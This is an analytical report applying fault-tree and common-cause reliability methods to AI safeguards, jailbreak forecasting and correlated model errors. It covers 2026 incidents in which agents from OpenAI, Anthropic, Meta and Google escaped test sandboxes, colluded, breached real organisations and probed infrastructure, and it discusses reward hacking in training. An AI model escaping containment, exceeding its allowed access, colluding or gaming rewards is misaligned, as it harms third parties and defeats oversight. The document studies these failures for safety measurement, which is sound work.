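Measuring failure rates through repeated runs becomes expensive when failures are rare. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a harder AISI exercise, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 3,000 runs without a failure needed to support a failure rate below one in 1,000 would cost about $500,000, and supporting a rate below one in a million would cost about $500 million.

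In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center looked for a way to estimate such probabilities with less computation. They tested methods for estimating how often a small model would rank a particular token as the most probable next token, given inputs from an exactly specified distribution. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran about 4 billion samples to establish the correct answers, then allowed each method only about 65,000.

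One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, tests many of them, and corrects for having chosen them. Suppose a model produces the output whenever, and only when, the input contains a word that occurs once in a million inputs. A tester builds a sample in which half the inputs contain the word, so half of them produce the output. The tester then counts each of those outputs as 0.000001/0.5 instead of 1, which is the ratio of the word's real frequency to its frequency in the sample. The average over the whole sample is one in a million, and a few hundred inputs are enough to estimate it.

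The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses only ordinary inputs. The tester fits a smooth distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculates how much of it falls where the model would produce the rare output. Importance sampling did better, and both methods beat plain sampling. But the models tested had at most four layers, and nobody can specify exactly the distribution of requests to a chatbot. Importance sampling also underestimates the probability if the search misses some inputs that trigger the output.

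Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, moved to full-size models and more realistic requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They used each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, which is q(d) in the version of Littlewood's formula for models that sample. A tester can measure this probability even if the behaviour never appears in the test. If the behaviour is a particular text, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token of that text.

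The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Under a standard assumption from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, the highest probability among n queries, p_max, follows

−ln(p_max) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that the tester fits to the data. Suppose the left-hand side is 20 for 100 queries and 15 for 1,000, which are probabilities of about 2 in a billion and 3 in 10 million. It falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so for a million queries it would be 15 × 0.75³, or about 6.3. The worst query in a million would then produce the behaviour about once in 560 attempts, although 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown nothing.

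Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by a model to gain power. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails if an attacker invents a new kind of jailbreak, or if a query contains a hidden trigger phrase that no test query resembles.

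### When the prompt, the tools or the model changes

The table sets these measurements against the five conditions.

| Measurement | Definable part | Observable failure | Counted exposure | Stable rate | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or person detector | Yes | Yes, on labelled images | Images or approaches | For a fixed network in a specified environment | Yes, through a fault tree |
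| Rule-breaking on τ-bench | Model with its prompt and tools | Partly, since a model is the judge | Tasks | Doubtful | Limited to the benchmark's setting |
| Attacks in AISI's simulation | Model with its prompt and tools | Yes, if testers check the actions | Runs | No | Direct, if the model would act the same way outside |
| Forecast of a rare output | Model | Yes, for a particular text | Queries | Only for similar queries | Depends on the output |

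For an agent, the part has to include the prompt, the tools and the program that connects them to the model, because changing any of these can change the rate. Help Net Security reports that when AISI reworded the task to confine it explicitly to certain local systems, GPT-6 Astra still attacked simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Rabanser and colleagues used one connecting program per benchmark and warn that another could give quite different results. In AISI's harder exercise, the success rate depended partly on a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines first.

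A new model version can change one rate a lot and another very little. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of AISI's runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. But completed supply-chain attacks rose from none with GPT-5.5 to 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 29.2% with the next model. In a harder exercise, taking over a simulated company's network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A fault tree based on GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have put the probability of a takeover close to zero, when with GPT-6 Astra it was nearly certain.

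Developers can repeat a 48-run test for every release, so they can manage failures this common. Forecasts extrapolated from the tail could extend this to rarer failures, but Jones and colleagues tested how far those forecasts hold as the number of queries grows, and a forecast for one model isn't evidence about its successor.

A company can make failure rates easier to measure by fixing the model version, the prompt and the tools. An airline that did this with an agent that only handles refunds could log every request, sort the requests into situations as Herd and colleagues do, and have people check a random sample from each situation. The airline could then measure the agent's failure rates much as it could for the sign detector, except when customers try to trick the agent.

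## How failures of different parts combine

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its answers with a classifier and watch for accounts that keep asking, so that harm follows only if all three fail. A fault tree represents this with an AND gate. Multiplying the three failure probabilities gives the probability that all three fail only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely.

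### Common causes and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several parts fail. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, separates the root cause (why a part failed) from the coupling factor (why the others failed too). Coupling factors are mostly things the parts have in common, such as a design, software, a maintenance crew or a room. If the air in a production room becomes too humid, all the gas detectors there become more likely to fail, though perhaps weeks apart.

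Analysts who know of a shared cause can draw it in the fault tree as a separate event, like the valve that supplied both cooling pumps in the reactor example. For shared causes too numerous to list, they often use the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each part's failures comes from causes that strike all the parts at once. The other failures are independent. For two parts that each have a probability of failure on demand of Q,

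P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

For a third identical part, the square becomes a cube. With Q = 0.05, the results are:

| β | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 0.0051 |
| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 0.0250 |

The total risk can't fall below βQ, however many layers a developer adds. At β = 0.1, the third layer removes only about a quarter of the remaining risk.

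Even a small β makes joint failure much more likely when the parts are reliable. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a national database of reactor failures, that about 1.1% of the events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start involve two pumps. If the pumps come in pairs, that is a β of about 2%, because each joint event counts as a failure of both. The two pumps in the reactor example each failed 3 times in 1,000, so if they failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 9 in a million. With a β of 2% it is about 69 in a million, nearly eight times as likely.

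The beta factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software company's manual. It also assumes that the parts are alike, but a refusal-trained model and a small classifier are not.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Spare copies of a program share its bugs. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The idea dates from the 1970s, but writing several versions was expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap.

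The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the 27 resulting programs on a million more inputs and compared their output with that of an extensively tested reference program.

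Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.0007 per input. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them too. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

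Some of the joint failures happened because students shared a misunderstanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which may be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson later found that even seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs could make both fail on the same inputs. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, whoever writes the code.

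Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, report that groups of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about a seventeenth of the rate for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001, more than 30 times lower. Averaged over all pairs, fewer than 2% of one program's failures coincided with a failure of the other, so a β about as small as the one for pumps was enough to produce this gap.

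Supporters of N-version programming, mostly at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students were casual programmers who had tested too little. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson themselves noted a more serious limitation, that they tested only one problem, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines.

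Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, criticized a common way of claiming extreme reliability, which is to assume that redundant programs fail independently. If three programs vote, each fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, the chance that two fail on the same input is 3 in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, a system with the same individual rates could fail anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours, so engineers have to measure joint failures directly.

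Measuring joint failures directly can take far too long. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and any two fail together once in 10 million. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the programs fail independently and claim that the system is hundreds of times safer than it is. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence but can never establish it for extremely reliable software. Their argument applies less to AI safeguards, because layers that each miss several attacks in 100 should miss the same attack often enough to count.

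### Seven alignment techniques

Developers of AI systems now often describe their approach as defence in depth, which means combining imperfect protections so that one covers for another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how well this would work for techniques meant to make an AI's behaviour match what people want. In its example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability stays at 0.1. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. With β = 0.1, all ten fail together about 1 time in 100, no better than a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01.

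Dung and Mai then assess seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Two of them train a model on ratings of its answers, which come from people in human feedback and from another AI in AI feedback. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. In amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns in a network's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

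| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost | Amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, amplification |
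| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, amplification, possibly Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

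The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore think that relying on them alone carries high risk, and that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways. They consider combining debate with representation engineering promising and say the pair would prevent almost all the failure modes, but they judge both techniques vulnerable to the last condition in the table.

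Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument and includes no experiment that ran two techniques together. They count a condition as a weakness if it brings a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so an entry in the table could mean a chance of 2% or 90%. No one knows how likely the conditions are, either. Two techniques that share five weaknesses could have a lower β than two that share one, if that one is far more likely to occur. The analysis can identify possible common causes, as Rausand's list of coupling factors does, but it can't estimate β.

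### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. These measurements matter because developers often use one model to check another, as in the tests of agents where a language model judged whether the agents broke rules.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The questions may explain part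 of this, because very accurate models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

Kim and colleagues then had some of the models grade the others. A grader that would have made the same mistake marks a wrong answer as right, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. For instance, if a model gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong and the grader shares 8 of those mistakes, the grader will catch only 12, and the measured failure rate will be 12% instead of 20%.

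*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) also found that models often make the same mistakes. Among the 15 models it tested, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. By comparison, 15 models with independent errors that were each right only 70% of the time would reach a correct majority on about 95% of questions. Shared errors aren't the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models can also outvote a stronger one.

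*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from separate research, so different questions could explain some of the gap. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left the correlation almost unchanged.

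None of these figures is a β. The 60% on the first leaderboard is the chance that two models agree once both are wrong, whereas a fault tree needs the chance that the second fails given that the first has. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, the measure is 12/28, or 43%. The share of one model's errors that the other repeats is 12/20, or 60%. Some of that overlap would occur by chance, which the beta-factor model counts separately. These are also errors on exam questions and forecasts, and two models that get the same legal question wrong might still catch different attacks.

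### Measuring β for safeguards

A direct test would run the same attacks through each safeguard separately and count the attacks that both miss. Suppose testers try 10,000 attacks, each safeguard misses 500, and 70 get past both. If the safeguards failed independently, the expected number would be 25. The joint miss rate is 0.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.55% to 0.88%, which corresponds to a β between about 0.07 and 0.14. This experiment is small compared with the bounty programmes described earlier, but the attacks would have to differ in more than wording.

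Measuring how failures combine requires running every attack through every layer, including attacks that another layer would have blocked. Ordinary service logs usually lack this data, because a blocked request never reaches the later layers. Testing an output classifier also requires harmful answers, which a model that refuses doesn't write. Testers would need a version of the model without refusal training to write them, and its answers may differ from those of a jailbroken model.

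Reactor engineers have to wait for joint failures to happen. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events in the database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for reactors but makes joint failure rates harder to estimate. AI testers can produce as many attempts as their resources allow, but they can borrow less from other industries. The IEC's guidance on quantifying common-cause failures covers only hardware-related failures, and Ma and colleagues found that the share of joint failures varies drastically even between kinds of reactor component.

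The harder problem is that β depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose two safeguards share no components and fail independently within each type of attack, but each misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 41% of clever ones. If a tenth of attacks are clever, each safeguard misses 5% overall. Both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.7%, which is about seven times the 0.25% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. The beta-factor model would give a β of about 0.3. If a fifth of attacks were clever, the joint miss rate would double to 3.4%, with no change to either safeguard. Sorting attacks by type and measuring joint misses within each type would help, as sorting by weather did for the pedestrian detector.

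Attackers who can keep trying will also look for inputs that defeat every layer, so a β measured on randomly chosen attacks is probably too low for them. Testers could pay people to beat the whole stack and record which layers each successful attempt would have beaten alone. This test would still miss causes outside the attacks, such as a configuration error that switches off several classifiers at once, so an analyst would have to add those to the fault tree as separate events.

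## Whether any measurable part governs catastrophic outcomes

The probability of failure calculated from a fault tree seldom depends equally on all the parts. In the reactor example, emergency cooling failed if one valve failed (probability 0.001) or if both pumps failed (probability 0.000009). Halving the valve's failure probability would nearly halve the total, while halving each pump's would lower it by less than 1%. Engineers quantify this dependence with importance measures, which can show whether the parts of an AI system with well-measured failure rates are also the ones that most affect the overall probability of failure.

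### Importance measures

A part's Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of total risk that comes from accident sequences in which that part fails. In the reactor example, it is about 99% for the valve and 1% for each pump.

Birnbaum's measure concerns change. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, defines it as the rate at which the system's failure probability Q changes with the failure probability qᵢ of one part:

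I(i) = ∂Q/∂qᵢ

If the parts fail independently, this equals Q when the part is certain to fail minus Q when it is certain to work. It is about 1 for the valve, since adding 0.001 to the valve's failure probability adds about 0.001 to the total. For a pump it is about 0.003, because a pump's failure matters only when the other pump has failed too.

The Birnbaum and Fussell-Vesely measures can give the same part different ratings, because Birnbaum's doesn't depend on how likely the part is to fail. The steel vessel around a reactor core has a high Birnbaum measure, since a burst vessel would probably cause the core to melt. Its Fussell-Vesely share can still be tiny, because vessels hardly ever burst.

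According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, regulators mostly use Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth, which is how many times higher the total risk would be if the part were certain to fail. Because different measures give different insights, a panel of experts makes the final decision about which equipment needs special treatment.

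A part governs a risk if it accounts for a large share of the total and realistic changes in its failure probability would change that total a lot.

### An invented tree for an AI agent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, its containment is misconfigured one time in 100, and monitoring misses one attempt in 10. If these are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million per task.

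Another path in the tree goes through a chip fault. If a task takes one device-hour, ByteDance's measured rate gives about 5 chances in 10 million of a silent error during the task. If one in 500 such errors lets a harmful attempt through, the path has a probability of 0.001 × 0.0000005 × 0.002, or one in a trillion.

| Event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely share | Birnbaum measure | Total if the event were certain |
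|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempt | 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 | 1,000 times higher |
| Containment misconfigured | 0.01 | 99.9999% | 0.0001 | 100 times higher |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.00001 | 10 times higher |
| Silent chip error | 0.0000005 | 0.0001% | 0.000002 | 3 times higher |

The chip error rate is the only number in the tree that has been reasonably well measured, but it has almost no effect on the total. Halving it would lower the total from 1.000001 in a million to 1.0000005 in a million. Chips would have to make a silent error in half of all tasks before their path contributed as much to the total as the other path. Monitoring has a much larger effect. If we know only that it misses between 3% and 30% of attempts, the total could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 in a million.

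Errors in the guesses affect the ranking less than they affect the total. If the guess for harmful attempts were 100 times too low, the total would be too, but the shares would stay the same because both paths begin with an attempt. A cause that breaks containment and monitoring together, as in the beta-factor model, would matter more. If one misconfiguration in 10 also switched off the monitoring, the chance of a miss after containment failed would rise from 0.1 to 0.19, and the total would nearly double.

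### What governed the risk in reactors

Before the reactor study, safety engineers had focused on the rupture of a large cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and transients (disturbances such as a loss of the pumps that feed the steam generators) contributed more to the chance of a core melt. No single system dominated the risk in their model, so cutting one system's failure probability even a hundredfold lowered the risk to the public by less than half, though reducing human error looked more promising.

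A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis soon found that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It thought the stated error ranges were much too narrow, but credited the study with working out the structure of many accident sequences.

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, causing a small leak of cooling water. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut them back. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and that human errors in responding to it made it "much worse". According to Wellock, the study regained credibility because it had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident.

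An analyst who knew only the failure rates of the valve and pumps would have badly underestimated the chance of this accident, because the pumps worked and people turned them down. But measurable parts did matter to reactor risk. A later NRC study of five plants found that station blackout, the loss of both grid power and backup generators, was among the main contributors to core damage. Diesel generators fail often enough for engineers to estimate a usable failure rate for that part of the sequence.

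The NRC advised caution about any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysts might have left out some events. By that standard, a one-in-a-trillion path in an AI tree isn't worth refining, because the chance that the tree lacks a whole branch is far greater.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 involved something like the main path in the invented tree. In the most serious one, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200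 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Four kinds of protection failed or were missing.

**Isolation.** The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested the sandbox, but gives no estimate of how often it would fail. A good estimate might have been impossible, because the demands on a sandbox depend on the model inside it, and a sandbox's record with weaker models is weak evidence of how well it will contain a stronger one.

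**Monitoring.** OpenAI has monitors that read models' chains of thought, but did not run them on this test. In the invented tree, this sets the miss probability to 1 and makes the total 10 times higher. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had already improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence about how often they would miss the next incident.

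People saw warnings and did not act on them. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised against stopping the run because they considered it unnecessary to stop. The company repaired the internal service after an outage in early July and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. The breach began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

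The decision of 27 June resembles the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island, and OpenAI had no failure rate for it. The company now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If it keeps records, it can count each such alert as a demand and each wrong decision to continue as a failure.

OpenAI did not measure how readily its models attack systems outside their task until after the incident. Preliminary experiments suggest that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and surrounding program that customers get. The first number in the invented tree could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 for the same weights, depending on the set-up.

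The number of previously unsolved tasks in the test also clearly affected the chance of a harmful attempt, and OpenAI could have counted them before the test began. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

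The attacks by 700 agents were much closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones, because agents took up goals and instructions that others had posted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so perhaps 2% or 3% took part, but it would be a mistake to treat that percentage as a failure rate.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model got into the systems of a real organisation. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a security company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. The earliest incident happened in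 April, and Anthropic found all three in July.

This is the only case with a published denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6. Counting the six runs separately gives about 4 per 100,000, but four of them reached the same organisation in the same test.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs were in environments with an open connection. If 1,000 were, their incident rate was 3 in 1,000, and the other 140,000 runs had no incidents. The average would then describe neither group, as with a large fleet of chips that has a few defective ones. The average also covers the whole chain of events, so it can't show how much of the protection came from containment and how much from the models' conduct.

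Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after concluding that the systems were real. Mythos 5 considered that they might be real but convinced itself they weren't, and a newer internal model stopped. One or a few runs per model are too few to support a comparison, as Anthropic cautions.

Anthropic's view of what had failed changed within a month. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed an operational failure and two alignment failures: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Someone recording the same events in a failure database could have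 entered them under different parts of the system in July and August.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given Meta's model access to the internet. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests. Irregular said the breaches at the various developers were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The article includes OpenAI among those developers, presumably for an incident other than the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its own infrastructure.

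One contractor's problem thus led the models of at least three developers to breach up to seven organisations. The number may be lower than seven because Anthropic and Google both describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, possibly the same one. If each developer had drawn its own fault tree and treated a contractor's misconfiguration as an independent event, the trees together would have implied that such a cluster was almost impossible.

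| Case | Parts that failed or were missing | Failure rate known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation, monitoring, response to alerts, the model's conduct | None reported |
| Anthropic | Contractor's configuration, monitoring, the conduct of two or three models | None reported. About 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, calculated afterwards |
| Meta | Contractor's configuration, the model's conduct | None reported |
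| Google | Contractor's configuration, the model's conduct until it stopped | None reported |

No company blamed a chip.

### How far the incidents can be trusted

Four disclosures are a very small sample, and none of the cases was a catastrophe. They are precursors, and a tree for a catastrophe would also need to include the events between an agent's escape and large-scale harm. Reactor regulators calculate, for each near miss, the chance that it would have led to core damage. Nobody can yet do that calculation with any confidence for an agent that has escaped onto the internet.

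The number of disclosed incidents also depends on each company's threshold for reporting them. Google's model stopped on its own in all three of its incidents. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not think they warranted public disclosure because they had caused no harm to the companies involved. Anthropic included a comparable case, in which its newest model stopped on its own, among the three it published. More cases may come out. Engadget notes that OpenAI later revealed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May.

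The independent check on OpenAI was limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, these would establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave. Such an investigation could take months.

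All the incidents also happened in security tests, where developers switch off some of the usual safeguards and ask models to carry out attacks. They are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would break out in ordinary use, but better evidence of which protections a developer can forget.

### Chip and software faults that change the model

The chip path in the invented tree is weak partly because the error must occur during the same task in which the agent misbehaves. A chip fault during training could have a larger effect because it might change the weights used in every later task. At ByteDance's rate, a 60-day run on 10,000 chips would have about seven silent errors, so some corruption is nearly certain.

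The effect on risk depends on the chance, c, that this corruption makes the model noticeably more dangerous. Suppose a damaged model attempts harm 10 times as often. The expected total is then 1 + 9c in a million. If c is one in 1,000, chip errors add about 1% to the risk, and lowering the chip error rate is still of almost no use. If c is one in 10, they add 90%, and halving the error rate would be one of the most useful things a developer could do. Nobody has measured c. The experiments with GPT-2 give some reason to think it is small, since rare errors left no visible damage, but they did not test safety behaviour.

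Faults in the software and tasks used for training are a much more serious candidate. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments (tasks and the programs that score them) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and reviewed them all. It flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards a model could earn by cheating.

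Anthropic then tested the effects of such faults. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then put it in simulations resembling the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several models already on sale, did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI similarly found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded this probing.

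A training environment comes closer than a chip to being a measurable part that governs the risk. It has a clear boundary, and reviewers can count the defective ones. But the count is unreliable, because Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. We also don't know how harm varies with the share of defective environments. The experiment used only defective ones, whereas a normal training mix might contain a few per cent. Cutting the defective share from 10% to 1% would cut harmful attempts tenfold if the two are proportional, but would have no effect if attempts rise only once most environments are defective.

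Misconfigured containment is also a software fault of sorts, and its rate is measurable. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. If 500 checks found 5 unsealed sandboxes, the estimated failure rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. This estimate would be good enough to replace the invented 0.01 in the tree, although it would not cover flaws that nobody knows how to check for, such as those in OpenAI's case.

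### A classifier as the last barrier

Misuse needs a different tree, because a person supplies the harmful intent and containment may be irrelevant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 people a year seriously try to build a weapon with a model's help. If the classifier fails to stop half of them, and 1% of those go on to build the weapon, there are 0.05 successes a year. Every sequence that ends in a weapon includes the classifier's failure, so the classifier's Fussell-Vesely share is 100%, and halving its failure probability would halve the risk.

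In such a tree a safeguard classifier clearly governs the outcome, and developers have more test data on it than on nearly any other safeguard. But the bounty programmes showed that its miss rate on a fixed set of prompts can't be used as the chance that a determined attacker gets past it. If that chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the estimated total ranges from 0.01 to 0.1 successes a year, the same tenfold uncertainty as with monitoring.

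The classifier's share also shrinks if attackers have another route. If people working without the model would succeed 0.02 times a year, the share falls from 100% to about 71%. It would fall further if a comparable model had no classifiers, because attackers could switch to it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon reach the abilities seen in the Hugging Face attack.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the safeguards on their released models would have flagged or blocked the behaviour in this summer's incidents. That is probably true, but partly because the agents had been assigned to hack, which the classifiers in those safeguards are meant to stop. An agent with a harmless task is harder to screen. In May one of OpenAI's agents, asked to complete a spreadsheet, could not open the files it needed and tried to attack an internal service to get them. A classifier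 that read only the request would have had no reason to block it.
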